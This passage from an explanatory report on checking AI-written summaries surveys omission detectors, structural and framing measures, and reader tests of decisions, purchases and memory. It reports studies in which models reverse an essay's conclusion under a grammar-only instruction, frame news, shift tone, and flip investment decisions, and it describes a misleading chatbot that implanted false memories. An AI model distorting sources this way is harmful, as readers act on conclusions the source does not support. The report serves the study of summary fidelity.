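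The score's main weakness is that it depends on who writes the list. If the list contained only the annual cost, summary C would score 1 and summary A would score 0. A person who knows the decision can write a good list for an eight-sentence report, but few people have time to do it for 580 sentences of hospital notes. If a language model writes the list, it may leave out the same facts as the model that wrote the summary, and the score will then be high despite the omissions.

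Lin and colleagues describe two attempts to automate the choice. MED-OMIT extracts the facts from a doctor-patient conversation, uses an LLM judge to find which are missing from the clinical note, and weights each missing fact by how much it changes a simulated diagnosis. This resembles Sparck Jones's test with the librarians, since a fact matters if it would affect what the reader decides. CARE uses LLM judges to score every source sentence for clinical importance and for coverage in the summary, then sets the cut-off for each score with a statistical method. According to Lin and colleagues, models' judgements of clinical relevance often differ from those of doctors.

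Deciding whether a listed fact is present can also be difficult. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested eight checkers on pairs of summaries that differed in a single fact. In one pair, one summary said that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well and the other said "a large share". They scored the checkers by AUROC, the probability that a checker ranks a random summary without the fact as more suspicious than a random one with it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect checker gives 1. The best of the eight, an entailment classifier, reached only 0.640. Several of the checkers were local imitations of published systems, so the originals might do better.

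### Learning from past summaries

Doctors have been writing summaries for decades, so hospitals have plenty of evidence about what belongs in one. OmitEHR uses this evidence instead of a list of what to include. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 admissions to one academic medical centre, each with its notes and its "brief hospital course", a clinician's account of the patient's stay written for the discharge summary. All the accounts were written before language models were widely used.

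The system has a training stage and a checking stage.

1. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence in the old notes with the clinician's narrative and labels it as absent, indirectly related or directly included.
2. A smaller model learns from these 2.9 million labelled sentences to predict which sentences a clinician would have used.
3. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100.
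4. An LLM judge checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100, and the system flags those it doesn't.

A check cost between $0.03 and $0.13 and took under 20 seconds on average, because the judge reads only 100 sentences, however long the record is. Asking a language model to rate every sentence cost about six times as much.

Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with the more expensive method on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians independently reviewed each method's ten highest-ranked omissions for each summary, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates as important omissions (56%), and both confirmed 71 (28%). The figures for the more expensive method were 83 (33%) and 17 (7%). The clinicians usually rejected candidates because the information was unimportant, and less often because the summary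 already contained it.

These are good results for a tool that suggests where to look, but they don't show how many omissions OmitEHR misses, because the clinicians didn't read the full records. The clinicians also saw a short AI-written explanation of each candidate, which could have influenced them, and the study included no decoys to test how readily they would confirm a harmless omission. OmitEHR's advantage in ranking sentences is also less certain. It beat GPT-5-mini by 0.828 to 0.806 on AUROC when GPT-5-mini's own labels were the standard, but on 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored 0.857 and OmitEHR 0.820, a difference that could be due to chance.

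OmitEHR's main weakness is that it learns from old narratives, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may not contain everything important. If clinicians in a hurry tended to leave out patients' worries about going home, OmitEHR would learn to rank such sentences low and would seldom flag their absence. A method like this also needs thousands of earlier summaries written for the same kind of reader, and the hospital manager has no such archive for sensor reports. If she had one, and its summaries usually left out weaknesses in the evidence, the trained model would not flag summary C.

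### Changing one fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE tests for an omission by editing the source. Changing a fact in the source should make the summary a worse match if the summary contains that fact, and should make little difference if it leaves the fact out. The reviewer needs the source, the summary, one chosen fact, a few plausible replacements for it and a language model whose word probabilities they can see.

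Suppose the chosen fact is that the sensor study had no comparison ward.

1. The model reads the original report and calculates how probable each word of the summary is, given the report and the words before it. The logarithms of these probabilities, averaged over the summary, give its likelihood score.
2. The reviewer changes "no comparison ward" in the report to "one comparison ward" and leaves the summary as it is.
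3. The model scores the same summary again, and the reviewer subtracts the second score from the first.

Change = score with the original source − score with the edited source

Summary A includes the words "There was no comparison ward", which are improbable after the edit, so its score might fall by 0.30, from −1.20 to −1.50. Summary C doesn't mention the comparison ward, so its score might fall by only 0.01, from −1.10 to −1.11. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern the method relies on, which is that a small change suggests an omission.

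Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained a fact that the other omitted. With a single replacement, the four models reached an AUROC between 0.713 and 0.779. Averaging over up to three replacements raised this to between 0.764 and 0.825. The method did best on quantities and less well on qualifications and the reasons for decisions, though each group had no more than 24 pairs.

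To check that the models were responding to the chosen fact, the researchers also applied edits from other examples, and the AUROC dropped to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to guessing. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it, so a reviewer might not need to invent replacements.

The method's main weakness is that its scores also depend on wording. Rewording the fact in the source without changing its meaning can alter the summary's score, because the words no longer match. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such harmless rewrites, the AUROC of the single-replacement version fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, no better than that of the ordinary entailment classifier. A summary that says "the study did not compare these wards with any others" conveys the fact as well as summary A does, but it shares fewer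 words with the report. Its score might therefore change less after the edit, and the reviewer could mistake a good paraphrase for an omission.

The test pairs were also artificial, because the researchers made the omissions by rule. An automatic check found faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, although removing those pairs changed the results little. The reviewer doesn't need access to the system that wrote the summary, because any model with visible probabilities can do the scoring. But she still has to choose which fact to change, and to do that she needs the list of what the summary must keep.

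## Changes of order, structure and emphasis

A summary can keep every claim on the reviewer's list, add nothing, and still mislead, because readers also draw conclusions from which claim comes first, how much space each side gets, which claims share a sentence, and connecting words such as "because" and "after". To check these, the reviewer has to return to the summary and the source.

Most structural changes do no harm. The table pairs a harmless and a distorting example of each kind, all based on the sensor report.

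| Change | Harmless | Distorting |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "The authors want a controlled trial before wider purchase. Falls dropped from 31 to 22 after sensors were fitted on two wards, but there was no comparison ward." | "Falls dropped from 31 to 22 after sensors were fitted. Sensors cost £48,000 a ward a year. Nurses reported nine false alarms a shift. Staffing rose in March. There was no comparison ward." |
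| Space | Summary A, which gives over half its words to the missing comparison ward and the trial | "Falls dropped from 31 to 22. That is nine fewer falls. It is also a reduction of 29%. There was no comparison ward." |
| Merging | "Sensors cost £48,000 a ward a year, and nurses reported nine false alarms a shift." | "Among patients with dementia, there was no reduction in falls and nurses reported nine false alarms a shift." |
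| Links | "Falls dropped from 31 to 22, although patients with dementia showed no reduction." | "After staffing rose in March, falls dropped from 31 to 22." |

The source lists the rise in staffing after the lack of a comparison ward, as one of the reasons to doubt the result. A summary could put it next to the drop in falls, and the manager would see that extra staff might explain the drop. The example that distorts by reordering puts it after the false alarms, where it looks like a running cost, as if the wards had needed more staff to answer them.

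The other distorting examples are similar. Three versions of one result look like three pieces of evidence. The merged sentence suggests that patients with dementia set off the false alarms. "After staffing rose in March" suggests that falls dropped from March, but the report gives only a six-month total. The last two examples nearly add a claim, but the reviewer should still record each difference once, as a structural change, because the fix is to separate the claims, not delete them.

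Evidence from online shopping suggests that order can matter a great deal. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people who read both product reviews and AI summaries of them tended to anchor on whichever they saw first. The study did not vary the order of claims within a summary, so it supports the point only by analogy.

### Measuring a structural change

To measure a change of order, the reviewer can number the shared claims as they appear in each text and calculate a rank correlation. The calculation uses the difference between each claim's two positions and the number of shared claims.

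Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A score of 1 means the claims are in the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. The distorting example has five claims, counting the sensors and the drop in falls as one. Two claims move three places and two move one place, so the squared distances add up to 20 and the score is 0. In the harmless example, the trial moves from third to first and the other two claims each move down one place. The squared distances add up to 6 and the score is −0.5, so the harmless example scores worse than the distorting one. The formula measures how far claims have moved, but not whether a claim has moved away from the one it helps to explain.

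Position in the source is also a weak guide to importance, since the sentence that matters most to the manager comes last in the sensor report. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) instead rates the importance of each person or thing in a document from 0 to 5 by counting how many of five summaries mention it. Like the pyramid method, this requires several summaries, and the ratings reflect the interests of whoever wrote them.

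Space is easier to measure, using the share of words on each topic or viewpoint. The staffing rise, the dementia finding, the recommended trial and the lack of a comparison ward take up 22 of the sensor report's 68 words, or 32%. In summary A, 15 of the 28 words (54%) cover the trial and the lack of a comparison ward, while summary C mentions none of the four. Both depart from the source's proportions, but only C misleads the manager. Word counts also don't distinguish a blunt warning from a vague one of the same length.

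To check the links between claims, the reviewer can list the connecting words in both texts and compare how each pair of claims is related. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) includes wrongly connected sentences in its types of summary error, as a "discourse link error". Readers also infer links that no word states, so connecting words are only part of the evidence. An example in *DiscoTrack* (2025), a test of how well models follow such relations, describes the end of a boom in sisal, a plant fibre, and a slowdown in the city of Mérida. The text never states that one caused the other, but the correct answer is that it did. A manager who reads "Staffing rose in March and falls dropped" may likewise infer that the rise in staffing caused the drop in falls.

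Programs called discourse parsers can label both kinds of link and arrange a text as a tree, in which each branch joins two passages by a relation such as cause or contrast. They make many mistakes. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) studied rewritten arguments using a parser that classifies relations with about 58% accuracy, and a newer parser was only slightly better. An apparent change in a link may therefore be a parser error.

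A check that runs only from summary to source can miss a lost connection between two facts. *SAUCE* (2026) scores summaries of conversations in both directions. When errors in speech recognition and translation removed such a connection, the faithfulness score did not fall, because the source still supported each fact, but the coverage score did, because the connection was in the source and missing from the summary.

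The remaining measures classify tone or framing. A sentiment classifier labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and a frame classifier labels the interpretation a text invites. Neither can identify a distortion from the summary alone, since an alarming summary of an alarming report may be accurate. The reviewer has to run the classifier on both the summary and the source, and even then the two could match in tone but make different claims.

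### Framing in news summaries

Framing is the interpretation a text encourages through its selection, emphasis and wording. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured how often AI-written news summaries contain framing. In one of their examples, a human-written summary reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. The AI-written summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products.

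The data were 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems. Three language models labelled each summary as framed or not framed, and the final label was set by majority vote. An expert in linguistics then labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure. Agreement between the experts and the models was 0.616, where 0 is chance level.

Pastorino and Moosavi used the expert labels to correct the totals. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had labelled as framed and 16.3% of those labelled as not framed.

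Framing rate = 0.778 × share labelled framed + 0.163 × share labelled not framed

If the models label 60 of a system's 100 summaries as framed, its corrected rate is 0.778 × 0.6 + 0.163 × 0.4, or about 53%. The correction keeps every rate between 16.3% and 77.8%, so it shrinks the gaps between systems. It also assumes that the labelling models make mistakes equally often for every system and topic. This assumption is hard to check with 320 expert labels across 27 systems, or about 12 each.

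Among the systems tested, all now old, GPT-4, Claude and Llama models had higher rates than smaller systems such as BART and FLAN-T5, and often higher rates than the human-written summaries. Size is probably not the cause, because larger models tended to have slightly lower rates than smaller ones in the same family. Some small systems may also have scored low because their summaries were too poor to convey an interpretation. Systems with extra training on this collection of BBC summaries had rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions.

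The rate also varied by topic. For human-written summaries, it was about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Nearly all the most capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many did on health and science.

Pastorino and Moosavi compared AI summaries with human-written summaries, not with the articles, so their results do not show that the models departed from their sources. If the BBC article on meat had described a growing scandal, the AI summary would have been closer to it than the human one. The human summaries are not a reliable substitute for the articles, since the journalist in the mayoral example added a year. To check fidelity, a reviewer would need to label the articles too, then look for framing that appears only in the summary.

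*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), which did compare summaries with articles, found a shift in the other direction. Summaries from the three AI tools it tested had less political bias and less negative emotion than the articles. On average, the articles supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The calmer tone is a change from the source, even if many readers would welcome it. A mild summary of a furious article loses little for a reader who wants the facts of the event, but it leaves out what someone studying the newspaper's coverage is looking for.

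### What editing does to an argument

Editing provides more direct evidence of changed emphasis. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

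The models changed conclusions even when instructed to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's version reverses the comparison, so that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and drops the "perhaps". It keeps the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer follows.

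Another essay listed four objections to the cars before concluding in their favour. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept that conclusion but reduced the objections to a clause about imperfect technology that needs development and regulation. Someone who checked only the conclusion would not notice that the opposing side had lost most of its space.

The models also changed the tone. When asked for general revisions, they increased words with positive associations by 37–54% and words with negative associations by 24–38%, while the students' own revisions mostly changed each emotional category by less than 5%. As the models replaced personal experience with impersonal argument, pronouns fell by 40–60%, and by 31–56% even when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

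In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote essays about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among people who had an AI model write much of their essay than among people without access to one. Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

Huber and Niklaus also had models improve arguments, including essays from the same collection, but found that the tone moved towards neutral. The two results may be compatible, because Abdulhai and colleagues counted positive and negative words separately, whereas Huber and Niklaus used a single score for the balance between them, which need not rise when both counts do. The studies also used different models. The most common change that Huber and Niklaus recorded in the essays was merging, and Llama 3.1 averaged between three and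 eight merges per essay. The discourse trees of the longer texts became shallower, which means the rewritten arguments had fewer nested levels of reasoning. Two reviewers still preferred the new versions 79% of the time, which suggests that a reader's approval is poor evidence that a rewrite has kept the original structure.

These findings apply only partly to summarising. A model editing an essay is allowed to improve it, but a summary has to leave material out, so losing pronouns and personal stories is normal in a summary and a serious change to an essay. The tone may also change in a different direction, since the news summaries had less negative emotion than their articles. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) found that when models retold real events, lost attributions and dropped content were more common in summaries than in stories, but only the stories reversed people's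 roles. The more freedom a model has, the less its errors may resemble those of a summary. The reversed comparison in the grammar edit is still a warning for reviewers, because a model that alters a conclusion under such a narrow instruction could also do so while shortening a text.

### Minority views

When a source contains a dispute, the space a summary gives each side affects readers' estimates of how common each view is. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (2026) models two opposite errors in conveying q, the true share of people who hold a view.

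Evened-out share = 0.5 + c × (q − 0.5), with c at least 0 and below 1

Exaggerated odds = (q ÷ (1 − q))ᵃ, with a above 1

Suppose 10% of residents oppose a plan. With c = 0.5, the summary makes it look as if 30% do. With a = 2, the odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81, so it looks as if only about 1% do. The formulas describe two possible errors but not how often either occurs.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found the second kind of error in tests of 18 models, though the effect was small. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on US tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The models summarised the opinions, and a program trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Scores were lower with every model for people who considered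 themselves in the minority, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

The researchers also used a program to pick out opinions that were unusual for their topic or stance. These opinions scored lower with most models, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

The groups identified by the two definitions of a minority overlapped by less than 10%. One person thought their view was unusual but had written, like many others, that it was too early to judge the tariffs. Another made the rare argument that tariffs were a way to restart conversations about race, but did not think their view was unusual. A reviewer checking whether minority views survive in a summary therefore has to specify which definition of a minority they are using.

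The scoring program's ratings correlated only at about 0.48 with human ratings, so small differences between scores should be interpreted cautiously. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that a summary is distorted, since one that gives a rare opinion little space may reflect the source accurately.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) found that film critics contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing, for about 40% of films. Some models, including GPT-5, could produce reasonable summaries of divided reviews unaided, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse.

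Aghaebe and colleagues got more consistent results by working out the balance of opinion before generating any text. Their system records each critic's verdict on each aspect and finds the overall description with the least total disagreement across the critics. A language model then turns that description into prose. The reviewer should still check how the prose describes a split, because "The pacing was mixed" could mean that half the critics loved it and half hated it, or that all of them found it average.

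### Whether emphasis can be neutral

Every text has to put something first, and the source's author also chose what to emphasise. Yet calling a change of emphasis a distortion seems to assume that a correct emphasis exists.

Research on public comments supports this objection. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models sort 1,260 comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to take part in a food assistance programme. The models correctly identified support or opposition in 93–96% of a human-labelled sample. But GPT-5.4 divided the comments into an average of 237 themes and Mistral Medium into 137, and the models' lists of themes had almost no labels in common, partly because the models used different names for the same theme. When the researchers supplied 17 categories written by experts, the deepest disagreements disappeared, but Najera and colleagues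 argue that the categories hid the disagreements without resolving them.

Standards of fairness also conflict. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 models on summarising groups of articles about the same event from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. Its measures included neutral tone, equal space for each side and space in proportion to the articles. If six articles come from the left, three from the centre and one from the right, equal space gives each side a third of the summary, while proportional space gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. No family of models did well on every measure, and all tended to give centrist views too little space. The study labelled articles by their publishers' general reputations, so an individual article may not have fitted its label.

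A fidelity review can check whether a summary represents opinions in proportion to the source, rather than whether it is neutral. *WARP* (2026) gives an LLM judge the actual distribution of opinion and tells it that equal weight for a 10% minority and a 70% majority is misleading. *REFER* (2025) has one model count the opinions in the source and another check the summary against the counts. In *Less Is More?* (2025), people choose the summary whose ratio of positive to negative opinions is closer to that of the original product reviews.

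Proportion is the wrong test when a rare claim is serious. If one of 100 reviews reports that a charger caught fire, a proportionate 50-word summary would give the fire half a word. The reviewer should start with what the reader needs for their purpose, and apply proportion to the rest. For the manager, this justifies giving a large share of summary A to the missing comparison ward and the trial.

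The alternative is for the summary to state its focus. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) deals with summaries that present one political perspective from a set of articles containing several. It judges them on whether they include the key content of that perspective and exclude anything its articles don't support. Similarly, a summary with the heading "Arguments for buying sensors, from a report that also gives reasons for caution" could concentrate on the drop in falls, but it still couldn't claim that sensors cut falls by 29%. The heading also has to reach the reader. If someone pastes the summary into an email to the manager without the heading, she has no indication that it is one-sided.

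## Testing what readers conclude

A reviewer who rejects summary C predicts that the hospital manager will conclude from it that the sensors work. Comparing the summary with its source can't confirm that prediction. The direct test is to give some readers the source and others the summary, ask them all the same questions and compare their answers, much as Sparck Jones proposed for the librarians.

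### Two texts, the same questions

The readers should resemble the reader on record, so a test of summary C needs hospital managers. The reviewer has to assign them to the two texts at random. If managers could choose, those who already liked the idea of sensors might pick the shorter text, and the reviewer would blame the summary for an opinion the managers already held.

The first question should be about the decision, such as "What should the hospital do next?" Questions about beliefs can follow, such as how much of the drop of nine falls readers attribute to the sensors. Questions about particular facts have to come last, because asking "Did the study have a comparison ward?" would alert readers of summary C to a weakness that it omits.

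Readers of the same text also disagree. Some managers would buy sensors after reading the whole report, perhaps because they skimmed it or worry more about falls than money. The test therefore needs a control to show how much answers differ when the text is the same. The simplest is a second group that also reads the source. These invented results are for 300 managers, 100 in each group.

| Answer | Report, first group | Report, second group | Summary C |
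|---|---|---|---|
| Buy sensors for more wards | 12 | 15 | 46 |
| Run a controlled trial first | 74 | 70 | 38 |
| Do neither | 14 | 15 | 16 |

Total variation distance expresses the difference between two sets of answers as one number.

Total variation distance = ½ × the sum, over all answers, of the difference between the two shares (ignoring minus signs)

The distance between two groups runs from 0, when each answer has the same share in both groups, to 1, when the groups have no answer in common. The distance between the two groups that read the report is ½ × (0.03 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.04. The distance between readers of summary C and the two report groups combined is ½ × (0.325 + 0.34 + 0.015) = 0.34, so about a third of summary C's readers would have to change their answers to match the report groups' shares.

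Small groups make the comparison unreliable. If 14% of managers would buy sensors after reading the report, two groups of 100 managers who read it will usually differ by less than 10 percentage points. With groups of 20, chance alone could produce a gap of about 22 points, so a real distortion might go unnoticed.

Even a large gap doesn't prove a distortion, so the reviewer still has to check whether the source supports the new answer. If readers of summary A chose the trial more often than readers of the report did, they would be closer to what the report recommends, probably because A gives them less text to skim. In the invented results, readers moved the other way, towards a purchase that the report advises against for now.

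### Language models as readers

Few hospitals would recruit 300 managers to check one summary. Using language models as readers costs much less, and a model can process a text a second time with no memory of the first. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used language models to test summaries of 597 documents from the S&P 100, a group of large US companies. The documents were 300 sections of quarterly filings in which management discusses the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors.

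GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as investors. They estimated the probability of three outcomes for the company's shares over the next quarter, based on either the document or the bullet points alone: "bear" (a return below −5%), "bull" (a return above 5%) and "neutral" (anything in between). The researchers averaged three readings of each text and treated the most probable outcome as the decision.

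A decision flip occurs when the summary leads to a different decision from the source.

Flip rate = documents whose decision changed ÷ all documents

The researchers also calculated the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, because a tiny change can cause a flip. If a model gives bear, neutral and bull probabilities of 0.10, 0.46 and 0.44 after reading the source, and 0.10, 0.44 and 0.46 after reading the summary, its decision flips even though the distance is only 0.02. A move from 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 to 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45 is not a flip, but the distance is 0.35.

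For the control, the same models read the original documents again. The table gives averages across the two models.

| What the models read | Flips, filings | Distance, filings | Flips, calls | Distance, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
| A summary made in one pass | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
| A summary made piece by piece | 30.1% | 0.133 | 29.8% | 0.138 |
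| A summary with instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |
| A merger of two models' summaries | 25.6% | 0.121 | 21.7% | 0.114 |
| The better of two summaries, after a check against the source | 19.5% | 0.096 | 19.9% | 0.106 |

One-pass summaries changed the decision on 31.5% of the filings. In the control, rereading the source changed 7.0% of decisions by itself, so the summaries can't be blamed for all of the changes. The difference is 24.5 percentage points. The researchers also tried an older way of shortening text, in which a program deletes the words that carry the least information. Its two versions did much worse, changing between 40.8% and 59.7% of decisions.

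On a subset of 150 documents, the researchers varied the summary length from 5 to 40 bullet points. The probabilities moved closer to those from the source as the summaries got longer, but the flip rate stayed well above the control rate.

The choice of summariser also affected the decision. When four models summarised the same documents in one pass, summaries from two different models led to the same decision only about 75% of the time on average. Some models' summaries made a company look worse than its filing did, while others made it look better. An investor who always used the same model could therefore be wrong about a company in the same direction every quarter.

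### The missing context

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues used a language model to split the filings into separate facts and sort them into three types. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts affect how an investor should interpret a headline, such as the fact that the rise came from a one-time sale. The rest is boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the one-pass summaries. Summaries of earnings calls lost less context because the calls are shorter, so more of their facts fitted into 20 bullet points.

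The researchers then added some of the missing facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. Restoring context brought back the original decision for 37% of the flipped filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts did so for 16–19%, so the extra length alone can't explain the improvement. The gap was narrower for earnings calls, at 33% compared with 19–27%.

This is good evidence that missing context causes some of the flips, but 63% of the flipped filings did not recover, so most of the flips remain unexplained. The categories also favour the result slightly, because the sorting instructions define context partly by whether a decision model would interpret a headline differently without the fact. The researchers therefore restored facts that a language model had already predicted would matter.

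A reviewer could run the same test on summary C by giving another group of managers a version that adds "There was no comparison ward". If far fewer of them wanted to buy sensors, the omission probably influenced the first group, and the reviewer could correct the summary by adding the sentence. If the answers hardly changed, the summary might also need to include the recommendation of a trial.

Flips on filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2% when the summariser was asked to keep context, and the summaries were not noticeably longer. On earnings calls the rate fell from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could be chance. The new instructions asked the model to keep whatever gives a number its meaning, such as last year's figure or management's own forecast. The model was also told that someone would use the bullet points to choose between bear, neutral and bull, and that the summary should lead to the same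 decision as the source. The original instructions mentioned no purpose and limited each bullet point to a single fact, which makes it harder to keep a qualifier beside its claim. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, so some of the improvement may have come from telling the model what the summary was for.

The best results came from a program that compared two of these context-keeping summaries, written by different models, searched the source wherever they disagreed, and chose the one that overstated the source less. Over the whole set, its advantage over a single context-keeping summary was small enough to be due to chance. In one example, executives at the defence company Lockheed Martin told investors that they could not yet put a figure on the company's opportunity in Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, and that older programmes might still cause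 losses. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning about losses, which changed the decision from neutral to bull. The program chose the other summary, which kept both qualifications and led to the same neutral decision as the transcript.

### When a changed decision is not a wrong one

The flip rate is measured against the decision a model made from the source, but that decision could be mistaken. A model may miss a warning deep in a long filing but notice it in a list of 20 points.

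Lee and colleagues have some evidence that this happens. They also used the summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share prices, and measured the rank correlation between its predictions and the returns that followed. The correlation was 8.3% higher with source-checked summaries than with the original documents, and 23.8% higher than with one-pass summaries. These figures imply that the correlation was about 13% lower with one-pass summaries than with the originals, so ordinary summarising made the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

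A reviewer checking fidelity would still record a flip that happened to make money, but the forecasting result is a reason to examine each flip before calling it a distortion. The reviewer should find the passage that explains the change and decide which of the two readings it supports.

The other limitation is that all these investors were language models told to ignore everything they knew about the company, which a human analyst would not do. An analyst who had followed Lockheed Martin for years might have known that Golden Dome was uncertain and discounted the first summary. A less experienced investor might have been easier to mislead than the models. Lee and colleagues leave testing people to future work. Until someone does that, a test with model readers is best used to find summaries that need closer checking.

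### What people buy

In an experiment at the University of California San Diego, 83.7% of people who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product, compared with 52.3% of those who read the original reviews, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

These figures come from a revised version of the research, published in December 2025 as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, which added the experiment with buyers. In the first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured only how summaries differed from their sources, and named a study of human decisions as a next step. Some other results also changed, including the share of summaries that leaned too heavily on the beginning of the source, which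 was 5.94% in the July version and 10.12% in the published one.

The published abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, and UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* repeats the phrase. The 32% figure matches the percentage-point gap between the two rounded shares, 52% and 84%. Readers of the summaries were 60% more likely to buy, since 83.7 ÷ 52.3 is 1.6.

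ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes participants choosing between two makers of household goods such as kettles and video doorbells. For each pair of products, one review was summarised in a more positive tone and the other kept its original tone. People chose the product with the more positive summary more often and would pay 4.5% more for it. The result doesn't show that AI summaries in general have this effect, because the buyers read summaries that were more positive than the reviews.

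Such summaries were not typical in the July version. Alessa and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 electronics reviews, and a classifier labelled each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the tone more positive in 7.9% of cases and more negative in 8.1%. Two of the other models were similarly balanced, but the fourth, Phi-3-mini, made the tone more negative over twice as often as it made it more positive. If the buyers had read a random selection of these summaries, the positive and negative shifts might largely have cancelled out.

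The experiment therefore shows that a change of tone in a summary can alter what people want to buy, but not how often summaries do this. A reviewer who wants to measure how often it happens should test summaries as the system produces them, without first picking out those that look biased. The models are also old now. The first version used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Phi-3-mini and two small Llama 3 models, and the university says the published version included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 3 27B.

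### What people remember

A summary can mislead even readers who know the source. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed 331 participants a short animation in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign. One to two days later, each participant read a summary of the animation and answered questions about what they had seen.

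Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% identified the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign. There were only two possible answers, so the misled group did slightly worse than guessing, which would have been right about half the time. The gap of 38.8 percentage points is roughly the share of people whose answer depended on which summary they read. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 96.6% of them correctly remembered whether it was day or night in the animation, so they had not forgotten all of it.

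*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that participants accepted the false detail equally often whether the researchers told them that an AI system or a person had written the summary. Neither trust in AI nor experience with it made participants less likely to accept the detail.

The source was a video, and the researchers planted the error by swapping the signs in AI-written text. The experiment therefore shows how one plausible false detail affects readers, but not how often models make such a mistake. To study real mistakes, the researchers separately asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the two animations. The most striking fault was that 19 of the 20 never mentioned that the car hit anyone. Someone who had watched the collision might well notice its absence, whereas few people pay close attention to a road sign, so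 the results for the planted error don't settle how this omission would affect memory.

It's also unclear whether the summary changed people's memories or only their answers. A participant who couldn't recall the sign might reasonably have relied on the summary. The comparison is between two summaries, so it doesn't show how many people would have remembered the sign without reading either.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) used a design closer to a fidelity review, because its source was an article. After reading it, 180 participants either did nothing more, read an honest or a misleading summary, or discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. The group that did nothing more provides a baseline, which a comparison of two summaries lacks. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*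 reports that the misleading chatbot had the strongest effect on memory and left people least confident in what they remembered. The researchers tested memory immediately, so the results don't show whether the effect would last.

The hospital manager has even less protection than these participants because she never sees the source. If she reads in summary B that sensors cut falls by 29%, she won't know that the report's wording was "may reduce". A colleague who read the report last week saw that wording, but after reading summary B he may remember the report as more definite than it was. He should reopen the report before he vouches for the summary.

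Comparing readers can also reveal a loss that isn't a distortion, since people ordinarily learn less from a shorter text. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which some participants learned about subjects such as gardening and health from a chatbot's digest and others from a web search. The chatbot users learned faster but could give fewer concrete facts. When they wrote advice on the subject, other people found it less informative and less worth following.

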